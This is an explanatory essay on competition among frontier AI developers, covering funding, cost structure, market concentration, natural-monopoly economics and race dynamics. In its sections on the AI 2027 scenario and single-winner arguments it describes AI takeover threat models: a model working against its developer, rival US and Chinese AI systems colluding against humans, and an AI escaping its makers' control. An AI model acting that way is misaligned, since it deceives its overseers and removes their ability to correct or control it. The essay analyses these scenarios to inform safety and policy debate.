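# Competition among frontier AI developers: one winner, a few firms, or many AI systems side by side

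## The developers and the two meanings of winning

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains some of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Such a model writes text and computer code, answers questions about documents and images, and can work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Training one costs so much that only a few companies attempt it, most of them American or Chinese. These companies have competed for customers, researchers, chips and capital since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. People disagree about whether the contest will end with one winner, a few surviving firms or many, partly because "winning" can mean two different things.

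### Who the developers are

OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and charges businesses to use its GPT models. Microsoft was its main backer for years. Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank anchored the $122 billion it raised in March 2026, according to The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026).

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It makes the Claude models and earns most of its money from businesses that pay by the token, a unit of text about the length of a syllable or short word. Amazon has invested or conditionally pledged about $33 billion and Google about $43 billion, according to figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. In November 2026, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as The Tech Portal reported in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching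 $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns and funds Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models reach users through Google's products and cloud business. Meta funds its models with advertising revenue from its social networks. It became known in the field for giving away its Llama models. Korinek and Vipra (2024) observe in *Concentrating Intelligence* that this strategy cost Meta little because it did not depend on selling access to models. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, offers its Grok models largely through his social network X. Before merging with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, xAI raised $20 billion, including $3 billion from the Saudi company Humain, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

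Another group of developers makes open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen team do this in China, and Mistral does it in France. Since anyone can copy the models for free, these companies try to make money by hosting them for customers or adapting them to customers' needs. In late 2024, Korinek and Vipra listed Alibaba and Tencent as investors in Moonshot, and Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung among the investors in Mistral. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and, according to Nairametrics, was close to a $12 billion funding round in October 2026.

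Some companies invest in more than one competing lab. In October 2024 OpenAI asked its investors, including Nvidia, to promise not to fund its rivals. Two years later Nvidia and Microsoft both bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside its stock market listing, and Amazon now has money in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk's SpaceX also earns from a competitor, since Anthropic has agreed to rent Nvidia processors from it for up to $120.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. These overlapping investments would suit an investor who expects several labs to survive, but also one who expects a single winner and doesn't know which.

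### What it costs to make a model and to run it

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a model into three parts. The first is pre-training, in which the developer runs a very large body of text through thousands of chips until the model has learned its patterns. This cost is fixed whether the model later serves one customer or a hundred million. The second is fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use and adds a smaller fixed cost for each application. The third is inference, or running the finished model, which costs a little each time someone uses it.

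If training costs *F* and each answer costs *c* to produce, the average cost of an answer over *q* answers is *F/q + c*. If a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent per answer to run, a developer that sells 10 billion answers spends an average of 11 cents on each, while one that sells 100 billion spends 2 cents. The larger seller can therefore undercut the smaller one with an identical product. Arguments that the industry must shrink to a few firms or to one are based on this cost advantage.

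According to its accounts, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of that, and Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. Calling such development spending "fixed" is slightly misleading, because a developer has to keep repeating it. By Korinek and Vipra's count, OpenAI released seven updates of GPT-4 in less than twenty months, and a lab that skips a generation soon has an outdated product.

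Computing capacity adds a second kind of fixed cost, since labs must reserve it years before they know how much they will need. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, The Tech Portal reported. But many of its customers can cut or cancel their spending at any time, as Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that misjudging demand growth by a year could bankrupt the company. A lab with an excellent model can therefore drop out of the competition because it ordered too many chips.

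### The layers beneath the models

Models run on chips in data centres, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of that computing capacity. Further down the supply chain, other firms make the chips, the memory and the machines that print the circuits, and below them others supply electricity and refined minerals.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares these layers on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a single seller gives 10,000 and ten equal sellers give 1,000. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

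| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print leading-edge chips | 10,000 | 1 |

By this measure the developers, who attract most of the public attention, work in the least concentrated layer. The model figure reflects how much people use each provider today, so it does little to predict who will be ahead in three years. The figures for the layers further down still matter to the contest, because the sole supplier of an input can influence who gets to compete.

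The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft each rent computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude to their own cloud customers for a fee, and build or sell competing models. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares, that these partners can see its prices and could favour their own models. The model business could stay crowded while most of the profit goes to the owners of chips and data centres.

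### Winning a market and winning power

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said that the aim was to improve the industry, whether his company was "winning or losing at any given time", as Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. This is "winning" in the ordinary commercial sense. A company can lose one year and recover the next, and even a firm with nearly all the sales remains subject to courts, taxes and governments.

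Others use "winning the AI race" to mean that one company, state or AI system gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals, including states. The phrase "at any given time" does not apply to this kind of winning, because the losers would get no second attempt. Both outcomes are called "winner-take-all", but the evidence for them differs. Whether one firm takes the market depends on costs, prices and how easily customers can switch. The prospect of one actor taking power depends instead on how fast a lead in AI can grow, how useful that lead is in a conflict, and what governments do in the meantime.

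A company can win in one sense without winning in the other. The Dutch company ASML has won its market, as the only maker of the machines in the last row of the table. It still needs an export licence from the Dutch government to ship them abroad, and it cannot get one for China. Conversely, a lab might stop selling its best model and use it only in-house, to speed up its own research or to break into its rivals' computers. Its market share would fall towards zero while its power grew. The United States was in a loosely similar position between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs and did not sell them. The first Soviet test ended that monopoly, so this kind of lead may not last either.

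At the extreme, the two meanings of winning become the same. Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI systems could do any mental work that people can do, the market for models would be the entire economy, and a company that dominated it would hold unprecedented power. They call this scenario speculative, but something close to it appears in an actual business plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the plan centres on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. On his reading, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Prospectuses routinely list dangers to the business for legal reasons, so the warning may be partly boilerplate. Even so, a lab that pursues recursive self-improvement to keep its customers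 is building the capability that, in most arguments that power will end up with a single holder, turns a small lead into a permanent one.

"Coexistence" also has two meanings. It can mean that several companies stay in business, or that several AI systems of comparable power hold each other in check, which is called a multipolar outcome. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft both sold AI products to the public that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Customers had two suppliers, but a hidden flaw in GPT-4 would have affected them all, and there was no second system to catch it. If the United States and China each merged their labs into one national company, customers in each country would face a monopoly, while two systems of similar power would hold each other in check. Competition law could address the monopolies, but it would not affect whether the balance between the two systems lasted.

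### Why the number of winners matters for safety

Developers publish safety commitments, which are promises to test, protect, delay or withhold a model under stated conditions. Amodei made a broad one after the share sale. He said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and under human control, whatever the business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Outsiders would struggle to check this promise because nobody has said how much confidence is enough.

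A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets capability thresholds and the safeguards that each one requires. For example, a company might commit not to release a model that can give a beginner real help in making a biological weapon until it has installed filters against such requests and protected the model's parameters from theft. Several of the labs publish frameworks and can rewrite them.

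The temptation to skip extra testing depends on how much a lab's leaders value second place. Suppose that two labs are racing, and that the testing would lower one lab's chance of finishing first from 60 to 40 per cent. If first place is worth 100 and second place 80, the testing lowers that lab's expected payoff by 0.2 × (100 − 80) = 4. If second place is worth nothing, the loss is 20. If the leaders believe that a victorious rival would endanger everyone, they may value second place at −50, which raises the loss to 30. This temptation doesn't require greed, and it is strongest for well-meaning people who distrust their competitors. The harm that the testing might prevent, some of which would fall on the lab itself, is a reason to do it anyway.

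The gap a company expects between first and second place therefore affects how much reason it has to be careful. A company that expects to share a market can accept a delay, whereas one that expects the winner to rule the rest will consider almost any delay too risky. Anthropic's position shows the tension between caution and competition. Amodei's promise in November was unconditional, but Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that the company will not slow the advance of the frontier unless the rest of the industry does too. The two positions are compatible, since a lab may hold back an unsafe model of its own without trying to slow the whole field, but only as long as holding back does not make it lose the race.

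The debate over how the competition will end has four main positions. One is that the first developer to automate AI research will outpace the others and become the sole winner. Another is that the cost of training and computing will leave room for only a few firms. A third is that many developers and AI systems can coexist, so no single lab has to outcompete the rest. The fourth is that this coexistence is itself dangerous, because rivalry among many powerful systems could erode human control even if none of them dominated.

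## The view that the first to automate AI research takes everything

The idea behind this view dates back at least to 1959, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once people had built a good enough machine, they could set it to designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. In the first sentence of a longer paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines. His argument is about machines and humanity, and it would hold just as well if ten rival companies set off the explosion together.

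In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of its rivals to gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to form a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. A singleton could be an AI system, a dictator or a democratic world government. Bostrom's answer depended on how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the transition takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second has started. If it takes decades, many projects will go through it at the same time.

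The best-known recent version of this view is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They meant it as a forecast, not a recommendation. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months and builds models that are especially good at AI research. *AI 2027* measures the effect with a "progress multiplier", the speed at which the company improves its training methods with AI help divided by its speed without that help.

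| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's newest model can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Assist human researchers, mostly with code | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Nearly match the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Outdo the best human coders, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research under human direction | 10 |
| September 2027 | Outdo every human AI researcher | 50 |

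By the autumn OpenBrain has signs that its best model is working against it, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. In one ending, a committee of executives and officials votes to carry on, and the AI gradually takes over and kills everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, builds an AI that obeys it, and ends up with power over humanity's future. The leader doesn't get quite everything in either ending, even though this is the scenario people most often cite for a single winner, because the runner-up is strong enough to bargain. When the AI takes over, it does so through a deal between the two countries' AI systems against the humans. When the committee keeps control, the American side gives the Chinese AI resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

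Kokotajlo's later statements are also less absolute than the claim that the first company to automate AI research takes everything. In September 2025, he told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that without international coordination, one to five companies would own the systems that matter. They would run millions of copies of about ten distinct AI minds, which would "get to decide almost everything". This would concentrate power to an extreme degree, but not necessarily in one company. In July 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his median estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

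### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a single winner has five premises:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. Each improvement speeds up the next.
3. Rivals cannot copy the leader fast enough.
4. A large lead in capability brings economic, political or military power.
5. Whoever holds that power will use it, or will be unable to avoid using it.

Good's intelligence explosion requires only the first two. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, treats the speed of automated research and the number of leading developers as separate variables. A reader can therefore expect an intelligence explosion without expecting a single winner.

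Those who think that AI can take over AI research point to METR, a group that measures the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. When *AI 2027* came out, that length had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024 and about every four months since. Coding suits automation because a computer can check the result. A developer can let a model use a lot of computing on a hard problem, keep the answers that pass, train the next model to reach them quickly, and repeat. Training a model to choose which experiments are worth running is harder because the feedback is slower and there is less of it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, human researchers still contribute this kind of judgement in June 2027, after coding is fully automatic. A critic can accept the coding trend and still argue that the need for human judgement will limit how fast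 research goes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, recast Good's explosion as a question of returns, meaning how much extra intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. *AI 2027* assumes a lot of friction. In its March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, yet its research goes only four times faster, because experiments need chips and each additional coder helps less. *AI 2027* also predicts that any one line of improvement will run out. A hundredfold speed-up might halve the cost of training a given model five to ten times within weeks or months before progress stalls. A critic can therefore deny the explosion just by showing that the friction is worse than *AI 2027* assumes. The AI blogger Beren leans that way, because developers have had to multiply the resources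 they put into training to get each constant gain in performance, and because training a successor takes three to six months however fast the AI comes up with ideas.

The premise about copying can hold even if labs fail to keep their secrets. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security staff at real labs assume Chinese intelligence has already got in. The theft fails to close the gap because China has 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power against OpenBrain's 20 per cent, and because OpenBrain soon has a better model that it keeps in-house. China's lag shrinks from six months to two during the story, but at 25 times normal speed, two months bring about four years of ordinary progress in training methods. Beren's more general condition is that the time the leader takes to double its capability must be much shorter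 than the gap to its nearest rival.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, is a later version with a closer race. Because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, it gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind. The American field still narrows, because the two rivals merge and the president then has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to the merged company. If close races end like this, boards and governments choose the winner, and they may not choose the company that automated research first.

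Defenders of this view describe three routes from capability to power. The economic route begins with AI doing office work and continues with robots, as the leader converts car factories to build machines that build more factories. In *AI 2027*, output reaches a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. On the political route, the paper's AI advises officials, trades favours and supplies convenient evidence, as lobbyists do, until the officials cannot manage without it. The scenario does not assume that an AI could talk anyone into anything. The military route consists of hacking, faster weapons design and perhaps defences that make an enemy's nuclear weapons useless. *AI 2027* concludes that the leading country "will by default accumulate a decisive technological and military advantage".

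Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, compares such a lead to the American advantage over Iraq in the early 1990s, according to 80eight's *What the future looks like with AI*. Better weapons let a smaller American ground force win, and he thinks a lead of two or three months could be decisive with superintelligence. But Iraq was much more than three months behind. The comparison works only if AI can compress many years of military progress into two or three months, and if armies can build and field the new weapons just as quickly.

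Beren mainly doubts that these routes are fast enough. Elections come every few years, and earning enough money to buy up the world's chips or hire away every rival's staff would probably also take longer than a lead measured in months. Attacking rivals' computers would be the quickest route, but the rivals would have capable AI systems to defend them. A critic could therefore accept that superintelligence would eventually bring enormous power but deny that the leader could gain that power before the others caught up.

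Kokotajlo points out that strong norms discourage the use of nuclear weapons, but no comparable norm would discourage the holder of superintelligence from using its power. He told Rodriguez that people at the labs describe their plan roughly as "We're going to build superintelligence first, before China, and then we will beat China." This is his paraphrase of their attitude, not a company statement. In the scenario, when China offers large concessions for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop while they are winning.

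The leader might try to take control out of fear as well as ambition. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a report on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a state that expects to fall under a rival's control may decide that its safest option is to cripple the rival's AI projects. The leader would then have a reason to strike before others could stop it. But if rivals can foresee a takeover and are able to sabotage it, the leader may never gain its advantage. Critics can also point out that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to subdue the Soviet Union. A defender might reply that doing so would have meant killing millions of people, whereas a superintelligence might let its owner win with far fewer deaths. An AI that had escaped its makers' control would also not share their scruples.

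All five premises have to hold, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each one an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument about a 33 per cent chance. That is well below the confidence with which people often state the view, but it would still be alarming for an outcome that nobody could reverse.

### Why a careful lab would race

If there can be only one winner and no second attempt, a lab that considers itself careful may conclude that it has a duty to win. Beren, who is sceptical of the single-winner view, explains the reasoning. Alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, takes work beyond building the system. If a careless team finishes first, the runner-up's knowledge of how to do this work makes no difference. On this reasoning, the careful team should cut safety only as far as it must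 to stay ahead, and try to slow the whole race where it can. Beren thinks this is largely the stated strategy of the leading Western labs. The strategy is hard to follow because a lab that cannot see its rivals' progress doesn't know how much safety work it can do without falling behind.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging the Western labs, gives a more cautious version of the case. Some projects may be more likely than others to invest in safety, guard their models against theft and avoid totalitarian rule, so it may matter who wins. Hurrying now could also give the winner a large lead, which would let it slow down at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence. But the note also warns that China might speed up in response, and that a project built to beat China would find it politically hard to stop.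 In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders must decide whether to pause. They have a two-month lead and some evidence that their model is dangerous, but they worry that pausing would hand the lead to China.

One objection is that every lab can reason this way about itself. Suppose two labs are equally careful. Each would run a 10 per cent risk of disaster if it took its time and won, or 15 per cent if it hurried and won. Each wrongly believes the risk would be 30 per cent if the other won. If both take their time, each has an even chance of winning and estimates the risk of disaster at 20 per cent. If one lab could raise its chance of winning to 75 per cent by hurrying while the other did not, its estimate would fall to just under 19 per cent, so hurrying looks like the responsible choice to each lab. But if both hurry, their chances are even again, and the true risk rises from 10 to 15 per cent.

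Some labs may be more careful than others, and a lab that believes it is more careful than its rivals could be right. But its belief is weak evidence, because its rivals can believe the same about themselves just as sincerely. A lab that wants outsiders to accept its reasons for racing needs to give them a checkable comparison with its rivals.

Some of the people who take the single-winner argument most seriously reject racing altogether. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, a research institute known for its pessimism about AI, argues that the scenario's only realistic ending is the one in which OpenBrain keeps racing. If that is right, even a careful lab gains nothing by coming first. Kokotajlo thinks that a few people controlling obedient superintelligences would be terrifying too, and he warns against aiming for the scenario's other ending, in which the leader pauses alone at the last minute.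 In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, his team recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, while companies in several countries would reach similar capabilities. Larsen, his co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The team puts the chance of anything like this plan happening at only 5 to 20 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

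### The investor's version

A milder version of the view, common among investors, is that the first company to reach general AI will lock in the profits. Beren traces much of the early case for investing in AI companies to the belief that the first could keep its advantage forever. The profits would come from customers' spending, which could be very large. Kokotajlo values automating the whole economy at something like $40 trillion a year. The winner would not have to dominate any state, and it might not need recursive self-improvement either, if its early lead brought in enough customers and money to keep rivals out.

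If rivals sold equally good models at lower prices a few months later, the investor's version would be hard to defend. The stronger version could still be true, because a lab can gain power without customers.

The stronger version is also bad for investors. Beren points out that under a singleton, property rights would last only as long as the singleton allowed them to, so shares in the winning company might be worth nothing. Investors need an ordinary monopoly, a company that can hold off every competitor but that a court can still force to honour its shareholders' claims. Whether AI development leads to one depends largely on costs.

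## The view that costs leave room for only a few firms

A company can shut out its competitors without any secret technology if it can supply the whole market more cheaply than two companies could. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly. Water supply is the usual example, because a second company would have to dig up the same streets to lay its own pipes. Several economists and lawyers think that AI models have similar costs and that the market could end up with only one or a few developers, even if no lab ever automates its own research.

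### When one firm is the cheapest supplier

The formal test for a natural monopoly is subadditivity, which means that one firm can produce a quantity *Q* for less than two or more firms could, however they split it. For two firms, the condition is that *C(Q)* is less than *C(x) + C(Q − x)* for every split, where *C* is the lowest cost at which one firm can produce a given quantity. If a model costs *F* to train and *c* per answer, one firm can supply *Q* answers for *F + cQ*, while two firms that each train a model need *2F + cQ*. The single firm saves *F* whatever the size of the market.

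This result depends on *c* staying the same. If answers instead become more expensive to produce as a firm expands, so that its total cost is *F + cQ + dQ²*, splitting the work evenly between two firms adds another *F* but saves *dQ²/2*. With *F* = 100 and *d* = 0.02, one firm is cheaper only if the market buys fewer than 100 units. A growing lab can usually open another data centre and run a copy of its model there, so the exception matters only if something about the firm itself, such as its management or its access to chips and electricity, becomes harder to expand.

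The answer also depends on what counts as one market. In *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024), at the research organisation RAND, adapted the general criteria for a natural monopoly to the way developers produce models, then applied them to the market at the time. They tested only pre-trained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, leaving out the chatbots and medical tools that companies build from them. Even among pre-trained models, two may be good at different things. A customer who needs both benefits from the second training run, whereas a second set of water pipes would only duplicate the first. A cost test that treats all answers as identical leaves out this benefit.

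### How many firms can cover their costs

A market can be a natural monopoly and still hold several firms, because a company enters if it expects a profit, even if this raises the total cost of supplying the market. Economists can use the Cournot model to work out how many firms will enter. In this model, each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, and the price settles at the level where customers buy everything the firms produce.

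Let the price be *a* minus total output, and let every firm have the same unit cost *c*. Producing one more unit earns a firm the margin on that unit but lowers the price of everything else it sells. When *n* identical firms have each balanced these effects, each produces *(a − c)/(n + 1)*, and the margin on each unit is the same number. Each firm's profit before its fixed cost is therefore *(a − c)²/(n + 1)²*. With *a − c* = 10, the results are:

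| Firms | Total output | Price above unit cost | Profit per firm before fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

If training costs 4, four firms just break even and a fifth would lose money. If it costs 25, only one firm can survive. When training costs 4, the four firms together spend 16 on it, where a monopolist would spend 4, but customers pay a much smaller margin. The total benefit, which is customers' gains plus firms' profits, is then 33.5 with one firm, 36.4 with two and 32 with four. Free entry can therefore bring in more firms than is best for customers and firms combined.

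The number of firms the market can support depends on how fast training costs grow relative to demand. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models has grown about 3.1-fold a year over 15 years. If training costs triple every year while the number of customers doubles, the market in the example goes from supporting four firms to three after one year, two after two years and one after three. If the number of customers also triples, all four survive. Korinek and Vipra see rising costs as "a growing force towards natural monopoly" but think it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

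People who hold this view suspect that high costs had already begun to push firms out in 2024. That March, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. All three start-ups had tried to build their own models.

The outcome also depends on how the firms compete. If they sell identical products and undercut each other's prices, which economists call Bertrand competition, two firms are enough to push the price down to *c*. Neither can then recover its training cost, so a second firm that foresees the price war will stay out. With the same costs, a market can have room for four firms under Cournot's assumptions but only one under Bertrand's. In late 2024 Korinek and Vipra thought the labs were close to Bertrand competition, with prices that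 barely covered the cost of running the models.

David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms that must build capacity before they set prices can end up with Cournot's result, because no firm gains much by undercutting a rival whose customers it lacks the capacity to serve. Labs similarly reserve computing capacity years in advance. But a lab can also switch chips from research to serving customers, so its capacity is less fixed than a factory's, and a price war is easier to start.

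### What makes entry expensive

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model and OpenAI had most of the market. In a draft of March 2024, Korinek and Vipra (2024) still called the market concentrated, largely because of its fixed costs. In the November version, published in a journal in 2025, they described "fierce competition". Sixteen labs had passed the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where users compare answers, and xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

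The two economists still expected economies of scale to push the market towards concentration, but they now compared it to the early years of digital platforms, when many companies lost money for years before one or a few survived. The comparison fits the crowded market of 2024, but it also makes the forecast hard to test, because a crowded market could either precede a shake-out or stay crowded. GPT-4's lead was poor evidence for a lasting monopoly, since it disappeared in little more than a year.

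Computing is the largest expense, but outsiders have only rough estimates of it, so any calculation of how many developers the market can hold is uncertain too. The March 2024 draft put the cost of Google's Gemini at $630 million, while the November version put the computing for Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini model, at $130 million. The two figures may not cover the same things, and such estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one.

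Companies that already own a lot of data have an advantage. Google can train on YouTube and Meta on Facebook and Instagram, while other sites have started blocking data collection since ChatGPT appeared. Korinek and Vipra cite one count in which 79 per cent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. A newcomer may therefore have to buy text that older labs collected for free. However, developers can now generate some of their training data with existing models, which reduces the advantage of owning a large website but increases the need for computing power.

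Researchers are scarce too, and they prefer to work where they can use many chips alongside other strong researchers. Korinek and Vipra point out that a new lab often has to pay researchers extra to leave the leading labs. Training more researchers takes years, and universities are losing the people who would teach them. The share of new AI PhD graduates going into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022.

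Large labs also benefit from economies of scope, which arise when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can check code, edit an article and plan a holiday. If training a general model costs 100 and adapting it to each use costs 5, one lab can cover ten uses for 150. Ten specialist firms that each trained their own general model would spend 1,050 in total. They could avoid most of that cost by renting someone else's model, as many companies do. Renting lets many companies sell AI products while only a few train frontier models.

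### Why a bigger market may not hold more firms

The free-entry example treats the training cost as given, but a lab chooses how much to spend, taking its rivals into account. The economist John Sutton worked out the consequences in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). He called such spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is sunk because the firm cannot get the money back if it leaves the market, and endogenous because competition determines how much the firm has to spend.

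In a simple version of his model, customers spend a fixed total *S* and choose the product that offers the most quality for the money. If *n* equal firms compete as Cournot described, each earns *S/n²* before research costs. If research costs are fixed at $10 billion per firm, a market worth $160 billion a year has room for four firms, and one worth $640 billion has room for eight.

Now suppose the firms choose their own research budgets. With four firms, one that makes its product 1 per cent better than the others raises its profit before research costs by about 4.5 per cent. With *n* firms, the increase is about *2(n − 1)²/n* per cent, which is 2.7 per cent for three firms and 6.4 for five. Under free entry, each firm's profit before research roughly equals its research bill, so if each extra 1 per cent of quality adds 4.5 per cent to that bill, four firms have no reason to change their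 spending. With five firms, each would gain by spending more, until they could no longer all cover their costs and one had to leave.

None of these percentages depends on *S*. When the market grows from $160 billion to $640 billion, the four firms each raise their research budgets from $10 billion to $40 billion, and there is still no room for a fifth. This weakens the hope that growing demand for AI will offset rising training costs, because growing demand may be one reason those costs rise.

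In Sutton's model, fewer firms survive when quality is cheap to improve, because each has more reason to outspend the rest. If a 1 per cent improvement in quality takes 2.7 per cent more research spending, there is room for only three firms. In AI, each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the amount of computing, which by itself favours a larger number of firms. But customers pay for useful work, and a small technical gain can make a model reliable enough to take over a task it used to keep getting wrong. Nobody has measured how steeply costs rise as models become more useful to customers. Sutton's model therefore explains why market growth might not help newcomers, but it does not predict how many labs there will be.

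Sutton's result is strongest when all customers want the same thing and differ only in how much they will pay. If some customers prefer the way one model writes code and others prefer a different model's style, a lab that outspends its rivals will attract fewer of their customers, and more firms can survive.

### Amodei's case for three or four firms

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he expects neither a monopoly nor a market in which competition wipes out all profit. Differences between models are central to his argument. He compares the market to cloud computing, where he counts "three, maybe four" players. That count includes only the large companies, since cloud computing is closer to a market of seven equal firms by Akimitsu's index.

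Amodei gave the example of a lab that pays $100 billion a year for computing. Half of the computing serves customers and brings in $150 billion of revenue, and the other half trains new models, so the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. He called these numbers stylised, not Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic was still far from an even split in the first half of 2026, when serving paying customers took only about 27 per cent of its computing costs.

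On this account, whether a lab makes a profit in a given year depends mainly on how well it predicted demand. If customers in the example spent only $90 billion, serving them would take $30 billion of computing, leaving $70 billion for research, and the lab would lose $10 billion. If customers spent more than expected, the lab would make more money but have less computing for research.

Amodei thinks diminishing returns will keep labs from putting everything into research. Raising the training budget in the example from $50 billion to $70 billion buys only 1.4 times as much computing and a slightly better model. The lab might gain more by spending the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring good engineers. The lab also needs revenue to persuade investors and cloud companies to pay for next year's computing.

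Amodei expects profits to last because of the Cournot result, in which a few firms that each act in their own interest do not push their margins down to zero. He attributes monopolies like Facebook's to network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as others join. In AI, he expects high entry costs, rather than network effects, to keep the number of firms small. He argues that a newcomer with $100 billion to invest would also need rare skills, and that its arrival would reduce the profits that had attracted it. He adds that models differ from one another more than cloud services do, even in the kinds of coding they are good at.

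Patel objected that the three leading labs were not making money. Amodei replied that each model could be profitable while the company lost money. A model might cost $1 billion to train, then earn $4 billion and cost $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. But if the lab spends $10 billion on the next model in the same year it earns that revenue, it loses $7 billion for the year. Amodei expects the losses to end when training budgets stop growing so fast, because computing cannot keep tripling every year in an economy that grows by 10 or 20 per cent.

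Patel's stronger objection was that a lab can earn a good margin only while its model is better than the alternatives. If the lab stopped improving its model, it might have two months of profit before others caught up, so it would have to keep making progress forever to stay profitable. Amodei disagreed, but he answered with the cloud comparison and did not explain what would protect the labs once their models stopped improving.

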